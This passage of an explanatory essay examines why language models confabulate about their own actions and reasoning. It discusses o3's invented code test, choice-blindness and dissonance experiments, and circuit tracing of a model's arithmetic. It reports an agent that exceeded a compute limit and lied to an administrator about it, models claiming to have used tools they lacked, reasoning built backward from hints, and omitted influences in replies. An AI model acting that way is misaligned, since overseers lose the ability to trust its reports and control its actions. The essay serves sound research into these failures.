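| 1 | 0.50 | −0.98 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.96 | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −8.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Even a small penalty would make guessing a prime a bad choice, but the penalty only helps if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Telling a model to answer only if it knows does not always work either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday on that condition, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

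Results in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, its safety report on the two models, show how much the scoring rule can matter. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 answered 59% correctly and gave false answers to 33%, while the older o1 model answered 47% correctly and gave false answers to 16%. If these are shares of all the questions, o3 left only 8% unanswered and o1 left 37%. With no penalty for errors, o3 scores higher, 59 to 47, but o1 would score higher, 31 to 26, if each error subtracted one point. Both models might have answered differently if they had been told about the penalty.

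OpenAI says that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, and that the cause needed more research. The increase is consistent with scoring that rewards guessing, but the figures do not show that scoring caused it.

The incentive also doesn't fully explain why o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop. A program that scores a final number gives no marks for saying where the number came from, so the incentive explains why o3 might offer an untested prime but not why it would say it had tested it. Other parts of training may have rewarded replies that people found convincing, and an answer that someone has apparently checked is more convincing than a guess.

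### Missing tools and agreement with the user

OpenAI trained o3 to use tools while it reasoned. According to the system card, o3 could search the web, crop images and analyse data in Python before answering. During that training, a statement such as "I checked this in Python" would often have been true. When Transluce tested o3 without the code tool, the model may have kept the habit of saying it had used one. A similar mismatch between training and use probably contributed to the mirages.

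Chowdhury and colleagues add that pretending to use a code tool may have helped o3 on some training tasks. A model that writes out what a program would do, line by line, can sometimes reach the right answer without running the program. On other tasks, such as testing whether a large number is prime, this method fails, and the model may still describe the result as though it had run a program.

Training with tools explains the model's claim to have run Python better than it explains the MacBook. The laptop more likely comes from human writing, where people who describe running a program usually have a computer. It may be an invented detail of the persona, like a chatbot's account of a weekend it never had, added to a false claim that came from tool training.

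Another possible explanation is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. People tend to prefer agreeable replies, so training on their preferences can reward a model for accepting what a user assumes. A user who asks "How did you test it?" assumes that there was a test. Sycophancy could explain some of o3's false claims, but it only partly explains the prime conversation. When the user objected, o3 agreed that the number was wrong but defended its account of where the number came from. If o3 had only been agreeing with the user, it could have dropped that account too.

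These causes could easily have worked together. The scoring could have made o3 more likely to offer a number, tool training could have led it to claim it had used Python, and the deletion of its reasoning could have left it with nothing to contradict that claim. Comparing the o-series with the GPT-series cannot separate these causes, because the two groups differed in both their training and their use of hidden reasoning.

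### Confabulation or deception

Calling the clipboard story deception requires showing that o3 had the correct account and gave a false one to mislead the user. The story made o3 look more competent than it was, but a person confabulating about a forgotten event may also look more competent, so this benefit alone does not show that o3 intended to mislead.

The system card also describes a case that is easier to classify. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave an o3 or o4-mini agent 100 computing credits for an urgent job and told it not to change the limit. The agent raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about the unusual usage, the agent claimed to have stayed within the original limit and invented another explanation for its success. The denial concealed a broken rule, and a record of the change would normally still have been in the agent's context.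 In the prime conversation, o3 instead claimed an action that never happened, and its reasoning had been deleted.

If the chain of thought just before the clipboard excuse contained "I never ran a test, but I'll blame the clipboard", deception would be the better description, whereas an attempt to reconstruct what had gone wrong with a test would fit confabulation better. Users could not check this because they saw at most a summary of o3's reasoning. In a section added to the system card in 2026, OpenAI reports that a monitoring model usually judges behaviour much better when it can read the chain of thought than when it sees only actions and final answers. Still, the chain of thought may omit what caused an answer.

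Changing the model's goals could also help distinguish deception from gap-filling. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 deceived people more often when its instructions said that nothing mattered except its goal. If o3 invented actions more often when doing so served a goal, that would suggest deception, while no difference would make gap-filling more likely. This evidence would not be conclusive, since a strongly worded goal might also make a model guess more.

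Researchers could also try to make the model more honest. In its work on detecting lies, Anthropic treats a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, and reports that prompts encouraging honesty and extra training against deception worked best. If such methods made o3 admit that it had run no test, it might already have had that information. Or it might have inferred the right answer from a newly learned general rule that chatbots without tools cannot run code.

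On the available evidence, "confabulation" seems the better description of o3's later excuses, because the deletion left it without a record of how it had produced the number. The original claim to have run a test is harder to classify. A missing tool and a learned habit could explain it without any memory gap, which would make it closer to an ordinary error about the model's own abilities.

### Invented actions in later models

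False claims in general became less common after o3, at least in OpenAI's own measurements. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 22.0% of o3's replies contained a major false claim, compared with 4.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. The rate for GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, was 20.6%, so o3 was not unusually inaccurate by this measure. But the measure covers factual claims, and a model could improve at facts about the world without becoming more truthful about its own actions.

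Developers still check newer models for related behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a 2026 model, includes tests for several kinds of deception. One test, labelled "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", covers a behaviour that OpenAI had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The label suggests that the model did use a tool in those cases, whereas o3 claimed to have used one that was not there. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, lists "input hallucination" and the disclaiming of tool results among the failures that Anthropic tracks. It also reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

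Some later models still lose their earlier reasoning, while others keep it. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.5 keeps its earlier reasoning throughout a conversation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which describes GPT-5.5, says reasoning is still discarded between turns. OpenAI changed the default with GPT-5.6, which, according to its *Model guidance*, can use reasoning from all earlier turns unless programmers change a single setting to restrict it to the current turn.

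The setting lets researchers test Transluce's hypothesis by comparing the same model's answers with and without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI published a related comparison in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol played a set of puzzle games under two conditions. In the first, the software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record became too long. In the second, it kept the reasoning and summarised long records. The model scored 13.3% in the first condition and 38.3% in the second. OpenAI says that without its reasoning, the model had to work out the game afresh at every move, although it could still see recent moves and brief notes.

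This suggests that deleting a model's reasoning can seriously affect what it does next, but the experiment changed two things at once and measured success at games, not truthfulness. A closer test would be to ask GPT-5.6 for a large prime without giving it a code tool, then ask how it had checked the number, with its earlier reasoning available in some trials and deleted in others. If it falsely claimed to have run code much less often when the reasoning was available, the deletion would be a likely cause. If it made such claims equally often, the deletion would probably matter little, unless the saved reasoning itself contained an invented test.

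GPT-5.6 is also an imperfect substitute for o3. OpenAI trained o3 to work without its earlier reasoning, but says it trains its current models with that reasoning available. Removing the reasoning could therefore confuse GPT-5.6 more than o3, and a rise in false claims might partly reflect the unfamiliar setting.

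## Language models told they made a choice they did not make

In the choice blindness experiment with swapped photographs, many people defended a choice they had not made. Researchers can try something similar on a language model by letting it choose between two options and then telling it that it picked the other one. This has the advantage that the model's real choice is on record, whereas in the o3 case nobody outside OpenAI could see what the model had done before it gave its excuses.

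In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran this experiment on fifteen models and a parallel one on people. Chatbot developers commonly show workers pairs of replies, ask which is better, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the answers. The reward model's scores then guide the chatbot's training. Language models can also do the workers' job, so Wu tested whether people and models keep track of their own preferences.

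### People judging chatbot replies

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of replies. After four of the 20 comparisons, Wu showed participants the reply they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a reply about the planet Venus, but the next page showed a reply claiming that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

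But participants can miss a swap without confabulating. Only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the swapped reply, as the Lucifer one did. Another 71 were too vague to match to either reply, and 69 fitted the reply that the participant had originally chosen. Wu treats those 69 as a sign of implicit memory. A more mundane possibility is that these participants barely read the new page and wrote down the reason they already had. If so, they were giving the real reason for their original choice, and the rate of clear confabulation is closer to 21% than to 91%.

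Many participants may also have had weak preferences to begin with. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Wu also trained reward models on data with deliberately swapped labels. Swapping 10% at random lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily overlook. But this doesn't show that choice blindness corrupts real training data, because a worker who fails to notice a swap on a later page has already recorded the original choice.

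### Fifteen models and a false attribution

The models came from eight developers and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. For each of 200 pairs, a model chose the better reply and explained why. The user's next message then took one of three forms:

- In the false attribution condition, the user calmly named the wrong reply ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked the model to elaborate.
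- In the pressure condition, the user named the right reply but called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider.
- In the control condition, the user named the right reply and applied no pressure.

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases. Pressure had a far larger effect, with a median acceptance rate of 91.4%. That figure covers thirteen models because a coding error mixed the two manipulations for the others.

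A model that changes its judgement under pressure has not necessarily said anything false about itself, because the user described its choice correctly and only added an opinion. Changing the judgement can be reasonable when two replies are about equally good, but a model that does so nine times in ten is not very useful as a judge.

In Wu's example of a model defending a swap, DeepSeek-V3 had chosen Response B and criticised Response A as vague and repetitive. When the user claimed that it had preferred A, it praised A for giving specific information and said that B went off on a confusing tangent. This looks very much like the human cases, but it was rare for this model, which caught 99 of 100 false attributions in the same pilot.

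In a further condition, the model's first reply gave its choice without reasons. Four of the fifteen models then accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the abstract's claim that blindness surged "from near-zero to over 50%" is based on this model alone. Six models still caught nearly every false attribution, and one model became better at catching them.

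Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by shallow text matching, while others go back to the original replies. The claim about text matching is doubtful, because a first reply of just "B" contradicts "you preferred Response A" as plainly as a longer one does, so a model that only matched text should have caught the swap. More likely, the written reasons helped because they gave the model an argument against the reply that the user now wanted it to praise.

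Wu also reports that models accepted the swap more often when their first preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human label, and a model can hold such a preference strongly.

### Rereading and remembering

Participants in the photograph experiment had to compare the face in front of them with a memory, whereas the models could reread their first answer. The low acceptance rates are therefore unsurprising. The highest rate, 33%, is rather strange, since that model accepted claims that the text in its own context contradicted.

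Deleting the model's first answer would not make its task equivalent to the human one. The remaining text would be the same whether the model had chosen A or B, so the network would compute the same thing in both cases. Its only evidence of the choice would be the user's claim, which it would be reasonable to believe. A person who misses a swap may still remember something of the original, as Wu's 69 participants perhaps did. The experiment with models therefore tests whether they read the record and contradict the user or, if the record is gone, whether they trust the user, but not whether their memory is faulty.

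### Choosing a number in secret

Wu's models had at least made a choice. People also ask chatbots about choices that appear nowhere in the text, such as when a chatbot offers to think of a number for the user to guess. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) examines whether the chatbot has actually chosen a number.

He gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

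These answers cannot be memories of a secret choice. The network's internal state depends only on the text it has processed, and every game contained the same text up to "DONE", so the network was in the same state at that point in every game. If the model later answers 3 in one game and 7 in another, the difference comes from the random draw that selects the answer, so the model had not settled on either number beforehand. Shkolnikov's software, not the model, inserted the word "DONE", but the network computes the same numbers for a given text whoever wrote it.

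When the instructions instead contained a choice, such as "Your secret choice for this game is index 8," both models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on the stated option. In another test, both models correctly gave the value listed at that position in all 160 cases. The models could use a secret choice if it was in the context. When an option was drawn at random and the software added it to the conversation, later answers followed that option about 99% of the time.

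Shkolnikov also asked the models to explain their choice in a sentence beginning "I chose index N because". They explained whichever option had come up. When the instructions also supplied a reason, such as the option being even-numbered, the models gave that reason. The prompt did not let them say that they had no reason, so the invented reasons are provoked confabulations at most. Still, the comparison shows that an explanation can sound the same whether or not there was a reason to report.

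This affects how to understand any later claim about what a model "had in mind". A chatbot that announces its secret number was 7 never had a secret number, so it is not hiding a different one. Unlike HW, who was wrong about when a real wedding took place, the chatbot is describing an event that never happened. Assuming that a model holds a secret can also mislead researchers. Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked models for the secret they were supposedly keeping, and interpreted the changing answers as a drift in belief. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift almost disappeared when the context contained a secret, so the earlier drift need not have involved any change of belief.

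Some claims of this kind can still be right. If the conversation had made one option overwhelmingly likely, the model would have given it in nearly every game and could correctly report that leaning afterwards. A reasoning model could also make a real choice by writing a number in its chain of thought before replying "DONE", but it could recover that number later only if the software kept the reasoning. A user who sees only "DONE" cannot tell these cases apart.

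### Preferring an answer labelled as its own

A model may treat an answer in its context differently depending on who supposedly gave it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 12B, to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. They then presented advice attributed to a fictitious second model and let the first model answer again. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead.

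Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With advice that opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see. But when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size, it departed from a visible answer 33.2% of the time and from a hidden one 31.3%, which is not a significant difference.

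Simple copying does not explain this. In another test, Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, which it could do without error. When the researchers replaced its first answer with the wrong one, it abandoned that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer.

This replacement is closer to swapping the photographs than Wu's method is, because it changed the record itself and not just the user's description of it. Gemma usually recovered because it could easily work out the right answer again, whereas someone choosing between two equally attractive faces has no right answer to recover. The test also recorded only whether the answer changed, so Gemma may have corrected the wrong answer without detecting that someone else had inserted it.

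Kumaran and colleagues compared the models' reaction to advice with that of an ideal reasoner as well. Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ disagrees. The model's confidence should then become

$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a)+(1-p)a}$$

For example, a model that is 90% confident should fall to about 79% if an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the formula. Supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy would make the model give too much weight to both kinds of advice, and that it cannot explain why the model holds on to an answer it can see.

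They attribute the attachment to a drive for self-consistency, but ordinary text prediction could also produce it. People usually stand by an answer they have just given and are less attached to answers given by others. A network trained on human writing could learn both habits without having a drive for self-consistency.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

A claim about consistency that drew more attention concerns cognitive dissonance, the tension people are said to feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. In Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), the psychologist Mahzarin Banaji gives the example of smokers who know the risks but seldom quit, and are more likely to question the evidence or remember a grandmother who chain-smoked until she was 90. In a classic experiment on dissonance, people write an essay against their own opinion, and their opinion then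 tends to move towards the essay's position. The theory predicts a larger shift if they believe they chose to write it.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried this with GPT-4o, and Banaji was one of the researchers. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin on four questions, after an instruction to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". In the main study, with 150 conversations per condition, the researchers either ordered a particular essay or told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful to them. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations, with higher numbers more favourable to Putin:

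| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

Ratings after favourable and hostile essays differed by 1.76 when the researchers gave orders and by 2.32 when they offered a choice, so about three quarters of the gap appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the essay's tone may carry over into later text. They base their claim of a "functional analog" of selfhood on the additional shift under choice, which they did not expect from a machine. According to another model's ratings, differences in essay quality did not explain this shift. The additional shift was clear for favourable essays but small for hostile ones, where it was not significant when the analysis used only GPT-4o's numerical ratings.

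Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first, simpler study three times. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings moved with the essay in every version, even when the user had supplied all the text. This is good evidence that the basic shift does not depend on the model having written the essay. But they did not repeat the experiment on choice, which the claim about selfhood depends on. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, insist that they claimed only mimicry of dissonance, not sentience, and say that new data refute the criticism.

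The effect of choice is also less well established in humans than the comparison suggests. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers, and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest attempt to repeat the classic experiment. Students who argued for higher tuition fees shifted their attitudes, but those given a choice shifted no more than those without one (Association for Psychological Science, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses the possibility that the instructions failed to make students feel they had a choice. On present evidence, GPT-4o's behavior was closer to the textbook result than to these students' behavior. Its training text presumably contained many accounts of that result, and it may have learned from them how people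 are supposed to respond.

### Coherence, agreement or text

A tendency to agree with the user explains why Wu's models gave way under pressure, but not why most of them contradicted the user about which reply they had chosen. Perhaps they deferred to the user's opinions but checked the user's claims about the conversation. This tendency also doesn't explain GPT-4o's ratings well, since the researchers had asked the model to disregard the essay. It could still have taken the request for a favourable essay as a hint about what the researchers wanted to hear.

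Cummins and colleagues point out that everything in a conversation affects a model through its context, so saying that the models merely respond to text does not distinguish them from a self-consistent model. A more specific explanation is that earlier content makes later content more like it, whoever wrote it. This fits the results with user-supplied essays but not the latitude experiment, where the same visible answer lost its influence when the researchers attributed it to another model. The two results are compatible if the influence has a different source in each case. An essay's arguments and tone can affect a rating regardless of who wrote it, while a one-letter answer gives the model little information to use except who gave it.

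The latitude experiment is the best evidence for some kind of coherence with the model's own past answers. DeepSeek-V3's defence of the swapped reply is evidence against it, because consistency with its first answer would have required correcting the user. Instead, the model contradicted the argument it had made one message earlier. HW invented an adoption to reconcile two claims, but DeepSeek-V3 fitted its story to the user's latest claim and left the conflict unresolved. Agreement with the user seems the better explanation in that case.

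Changing only the attribution would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat Wu's experiment but credit the first choice to another model, then misstate what that model had preferred. If models accepted this error just as often, their acceptance would depend little on any self-model. The experiment on choice could also include user-supplied essays. If the offer of a free choice still increased the shift, the wording of the offer would be a more likely cause than any sense of having written the essay.

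## How a model does a sum and how it says it did

A chatbot that never picked a secret number has no choice to report, but a model doing a sum does compute an answer. Researchers can trace part of that computation and compare it with the model's account. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model from the Texas and California example. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, but its activations pointed to a different method.

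### Two paths to 95

The researchers describe the computation in terms of features, which are patterns of activity they can match to a recognisable idea such as "ends in 9". Haiku worked out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel. On the first path, a feature for adding something near 57 led to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which led to one for sums near 92. On the second path, features for the final digits led to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

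| | Haiku's account | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15 | A memorised link from endings 6 and 9 to the ending 5 |
| First digit | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | An estimate that the sum is near 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both at once |

Haiku's account was therefore partly right. Like schoolchildren, it had memorised what 6 and 9 make. But its claim to have carried was false, since the first digit apparently came from an estimate of the whole sum.

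The researchers checked that Haiku had used the same features for the sum in the conversation as for the sum alone. They traced how it produced "95" but not how it later produced "carried the 1", so their account of where the explanation came from is an inference. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process that nobody described to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary, says only that this may be why the explanation doesn't match the method Haiku used.

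Unlike o3, Haiku could in principle have drawn on its earlier computation, because no software had deleted anything between its answer and the question about its method. It had probably never needed to, since people nearly always describe the schoolbook method.

Haiku's reply can also be read more charitably, as a demonstration that its answer is right. People often ask "How did you get that?" for this purpose, and the schoolbook method does show that 95 is right. A maths teacher who knew the answer at a glance might give a pupil the same explanation. The request would be less ambiguous if it asked Haiku to distinguish the method it had used from the one it would teach.

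The one-word limit also restricts the finding to sums that a model does without written working. If Haiku had written out the carry before answering, the carry would have been in its context and might have helped to produce the 95.

### How the researchers traced the paths

Individual units in a network are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, trained to reproduce the output of the model's neuron layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. The version for Haiku had 30 million features. To label the arithmetic features, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature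 for one pair of final digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

They then take a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature $s$ is, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later feature $t$. The contributions reaching a feature add up to its total input, so the researchers can follow the largest ones backwards from "95" to the prompt. The full map can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the map explains.

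The map describes the substitute network, which may work differently from Haiku, so the researchers also altered Haiku itself. One test used a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared 36 years after 1959, and Haiku predicted the year 1995 partly through the same feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

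This is good evidence that the feature sets the last digit, but weak evidence against carrying. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 exceed ten, so a model that carried would have made the same change. Swapping in a feature for endings 1 and 2 would be more informative. If Haiku carries, its answer to 36 + 59 should change from 95 to 83, because there is no longer anything to carry. If it estimates the size separately, the answer should be 93.

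Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The method also treats the model's attention, which moves information from earlier words to later ones, as fixed, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one word and not another.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small artificial network, whose real computation was known, in which a transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a set of parallel single steps. The replacement matched the network's behaviour but hid how it worked, and the pressure to use few features encouraged this. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but a tool that can make sequential steps look parallel is not ideal for showing that Haiku works in parallel while the schoolbook method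 works in sequence. The estimate near 92 is harder to dismiss because carrying does not require one, so Haiku probably does use a size estimate. It is less certain whether Haiku also does anything like carrying.

### Reasons built backwards from a hint

Lindsey and colleagues also traced reasoning that Haiku wrote before its answer. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it would use the square root of 64, and features for that step were active. When asked for a result that depended on the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It had no calculator, and the map showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which means making a statement without caring whether it is true.

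In a third case, the user claimed to have worked out the cosine problem by hand and gotten 4. Haiku's method required multiplying the cosine by 5, so it worked backward from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated this. When the researchers changed the hint, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new target. In the square-root problem, a wrong hint caused some second-guessing but did not change the answer.

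Tracing activations takes hours of work and access to the model's internals, so most researchers use hint experiments instead. They ask a question with and without a planted cue, select the cases where the cue changed the answer, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In an early study, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

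Later models did somewhat better. Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt, and Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) puts the rate in the same study at well under 20%, possibly because rates differed between kinds of hint.

A newer test by Yüksel and colleagues compared the internal reasoning of twelve reasoning models with the replies shown to users. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models acknowledged the planted signals 87.5% of the time in their internal reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their replies. These rates are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, since the models and cues differed, but they suggest that the reply often omits something the model had already written down.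 If so, the reply still misleads users who see nothing else, but confabulation is the wrong description, because the real influence was in the model's own context and there was no gap to fill.

Barez and colleagues also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that hint experiments can overstate the problem. One reason might be that leaving out a cue does not make the rest of an explanation false. If a student glances at a neighbour's answer, then finds a valid proof and mentions only the proof, the student has left out something important, but the proof may still be why they kept the answer. The cosine case is worse than an omission because Haiku invented the 0.8 to fit the hint.

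Many researchers rely on this reasoning text anyway. Barez and colleagues looked at 1,000 papers on chain of thought, dated between April 2024 and June 2025, and estimate that 21.7% made claims that depend on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation. They used GPT-4o to classify the papers, so the figure is approximate.

### Following a document and claiming to know

Jeripity Venkata's own study, published in May 2026, examined a more common influence than a planted hint, a document that contradicts what a model learned in training. Eight models answered 200 factual questions. In one condition, the model's earlier answer about who directed a film appeared in the conversation, followed by a message claiming to have found a source that named somebody else. The model then wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a final answer. In other conditions,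 the model had instructions to use only the document or to rely on its own knowledge.

Some models followed the document but claimed to have known the false fact independently. When asked about The Hague and given a document that placed it in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick claimed to have found a village of that name in Nebraska, though no such village exists. Among replies that followed the document, an automatic detector flagged between 3.6% (DeepSeek R1) and 15.2% (Llama) as confabulations of this kind. A manual check found that about 40% of the flagged replies were false positives, which would reduce Llama's rate to about 9%.

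The detector's rates may not be upper bounds, although Jeripity Venkata calls them that. The detector searches for phrases such as "I know" near the false fact, so it can miss a claim worded differently. The rates also include replies from the condition in which models were told to use only the document. Models almost always followed the document in that condition, so those replies make up roughly two thirds of the 2,263 in the published table (the text also gives the total as 2,763). Claiming independent knowledge would be odd under that instruction, so the rate may be higher where a model had to choose which source to trust.

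The study's main result is that the reasoning barely changed in 71 cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The reasoning in these pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recited the same facts about the Japanese comet hunter Tsutomu Seki whether or not it accepted a document calling him a politician.

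Jeripity Venkata concludes that reading a model's argument is the wrong way to find out why it decided as it did. The comparison supports this less strongly than it appears to, because before measuring similarity, the study removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are the ones most likely to explain why the answer changed. The remaining facts matched because both arguments were about Seki. GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change reliably with its answer. In the pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, it cited specific facts when the document arrived in a follow-up message, and said it had no specific knowledge when instructed to rely on what it knew.

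### Explanations after the truth is revealed

People often ask a chatbot to explain a mistake after correcting it. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, studied such explanations using three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest wrote the most formal answer, and the oldest wrote about season tickets for ice hockey. Six models matched each answer to a writer, stated their confidence and named the cue they had used. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct matches and asked the model why it had made its original choices.

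The table shows the models' accuracy and confidence when they saw the texts without any background, and how many of their later explanations contained a word beginning with "stereotyp". Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Explanations mentioning stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
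| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate and the most confident, but its explanations were the most self-critical. Lee takes this as evidence that such explanations are plausible text rather than a record of how the model judged. The bottom three rows give this some support. Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek made much the same mistake, most often attributing the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, but only DeepSeek regularly mentioned stereotypes. It also opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, so the difference is probably one of style.

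But DeepSeek may have been right about itself. If it gave the formal answer to an adult because formal writing seemed adult, it did rely on a stereotype. Poor judgement doesn't count against the explanation, since someone can choose badly and still explain the choice correctly. DeepSeek also couldn't have applied the lesson in other sessions, because each one started afresh.

The model's confession to stereotyping does not show that it had access to its reasons. By then its context contained its choices, the cues it had named and the correct matches, and anyone reading that record could have suggested stereotyping. Researchers could test this by falsely telling a model that its correct matches were wrong. If it confessed to stereotyping just as readily, the confession would depend on the correction and not on how it had made the choice. Lee's study also used only three texts, and counting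 words does not distinguish a confession from a passing mention.

### Evidence that models can describe their own decisions

The strongest evidence for accurate self-explanation comes from experiments in which researchers set the causes of a model's decisions. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as which flat to buy, according to randomly generated preferences. One model might learn to give natural light a lot of weight and quiet almost none. When the researchers asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, the answers matched the trained preferences fairly well. Further training made the answers more accurate, even for kinds of decision that training had not covered.

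General knowledge about what buyers want cannot explain this result, because the models were trained on random preferences. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have given a plausible reason without knowing anything about their own choice, but a plausible guess would often be wrong here. The reports depended on the trained preferences, so they count as grounded. But the models may not have observed themselves deciding, since training on many choices may have given them a general disposition that also shapes what they say about flats.

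Jeripity Venkata's study offers weaker evidence that self-reports help predict behaviour. On obscure questions, models rated their confidence at 2.98 on average when they followed the document and 4.42 when they resisted it. Confidence was slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, though prior knowledge explained only about 2% of the variation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception. Its confidence predicted its choices in one condition, but when told to rely on its own knowledge, it still often followed the document with high confidence.

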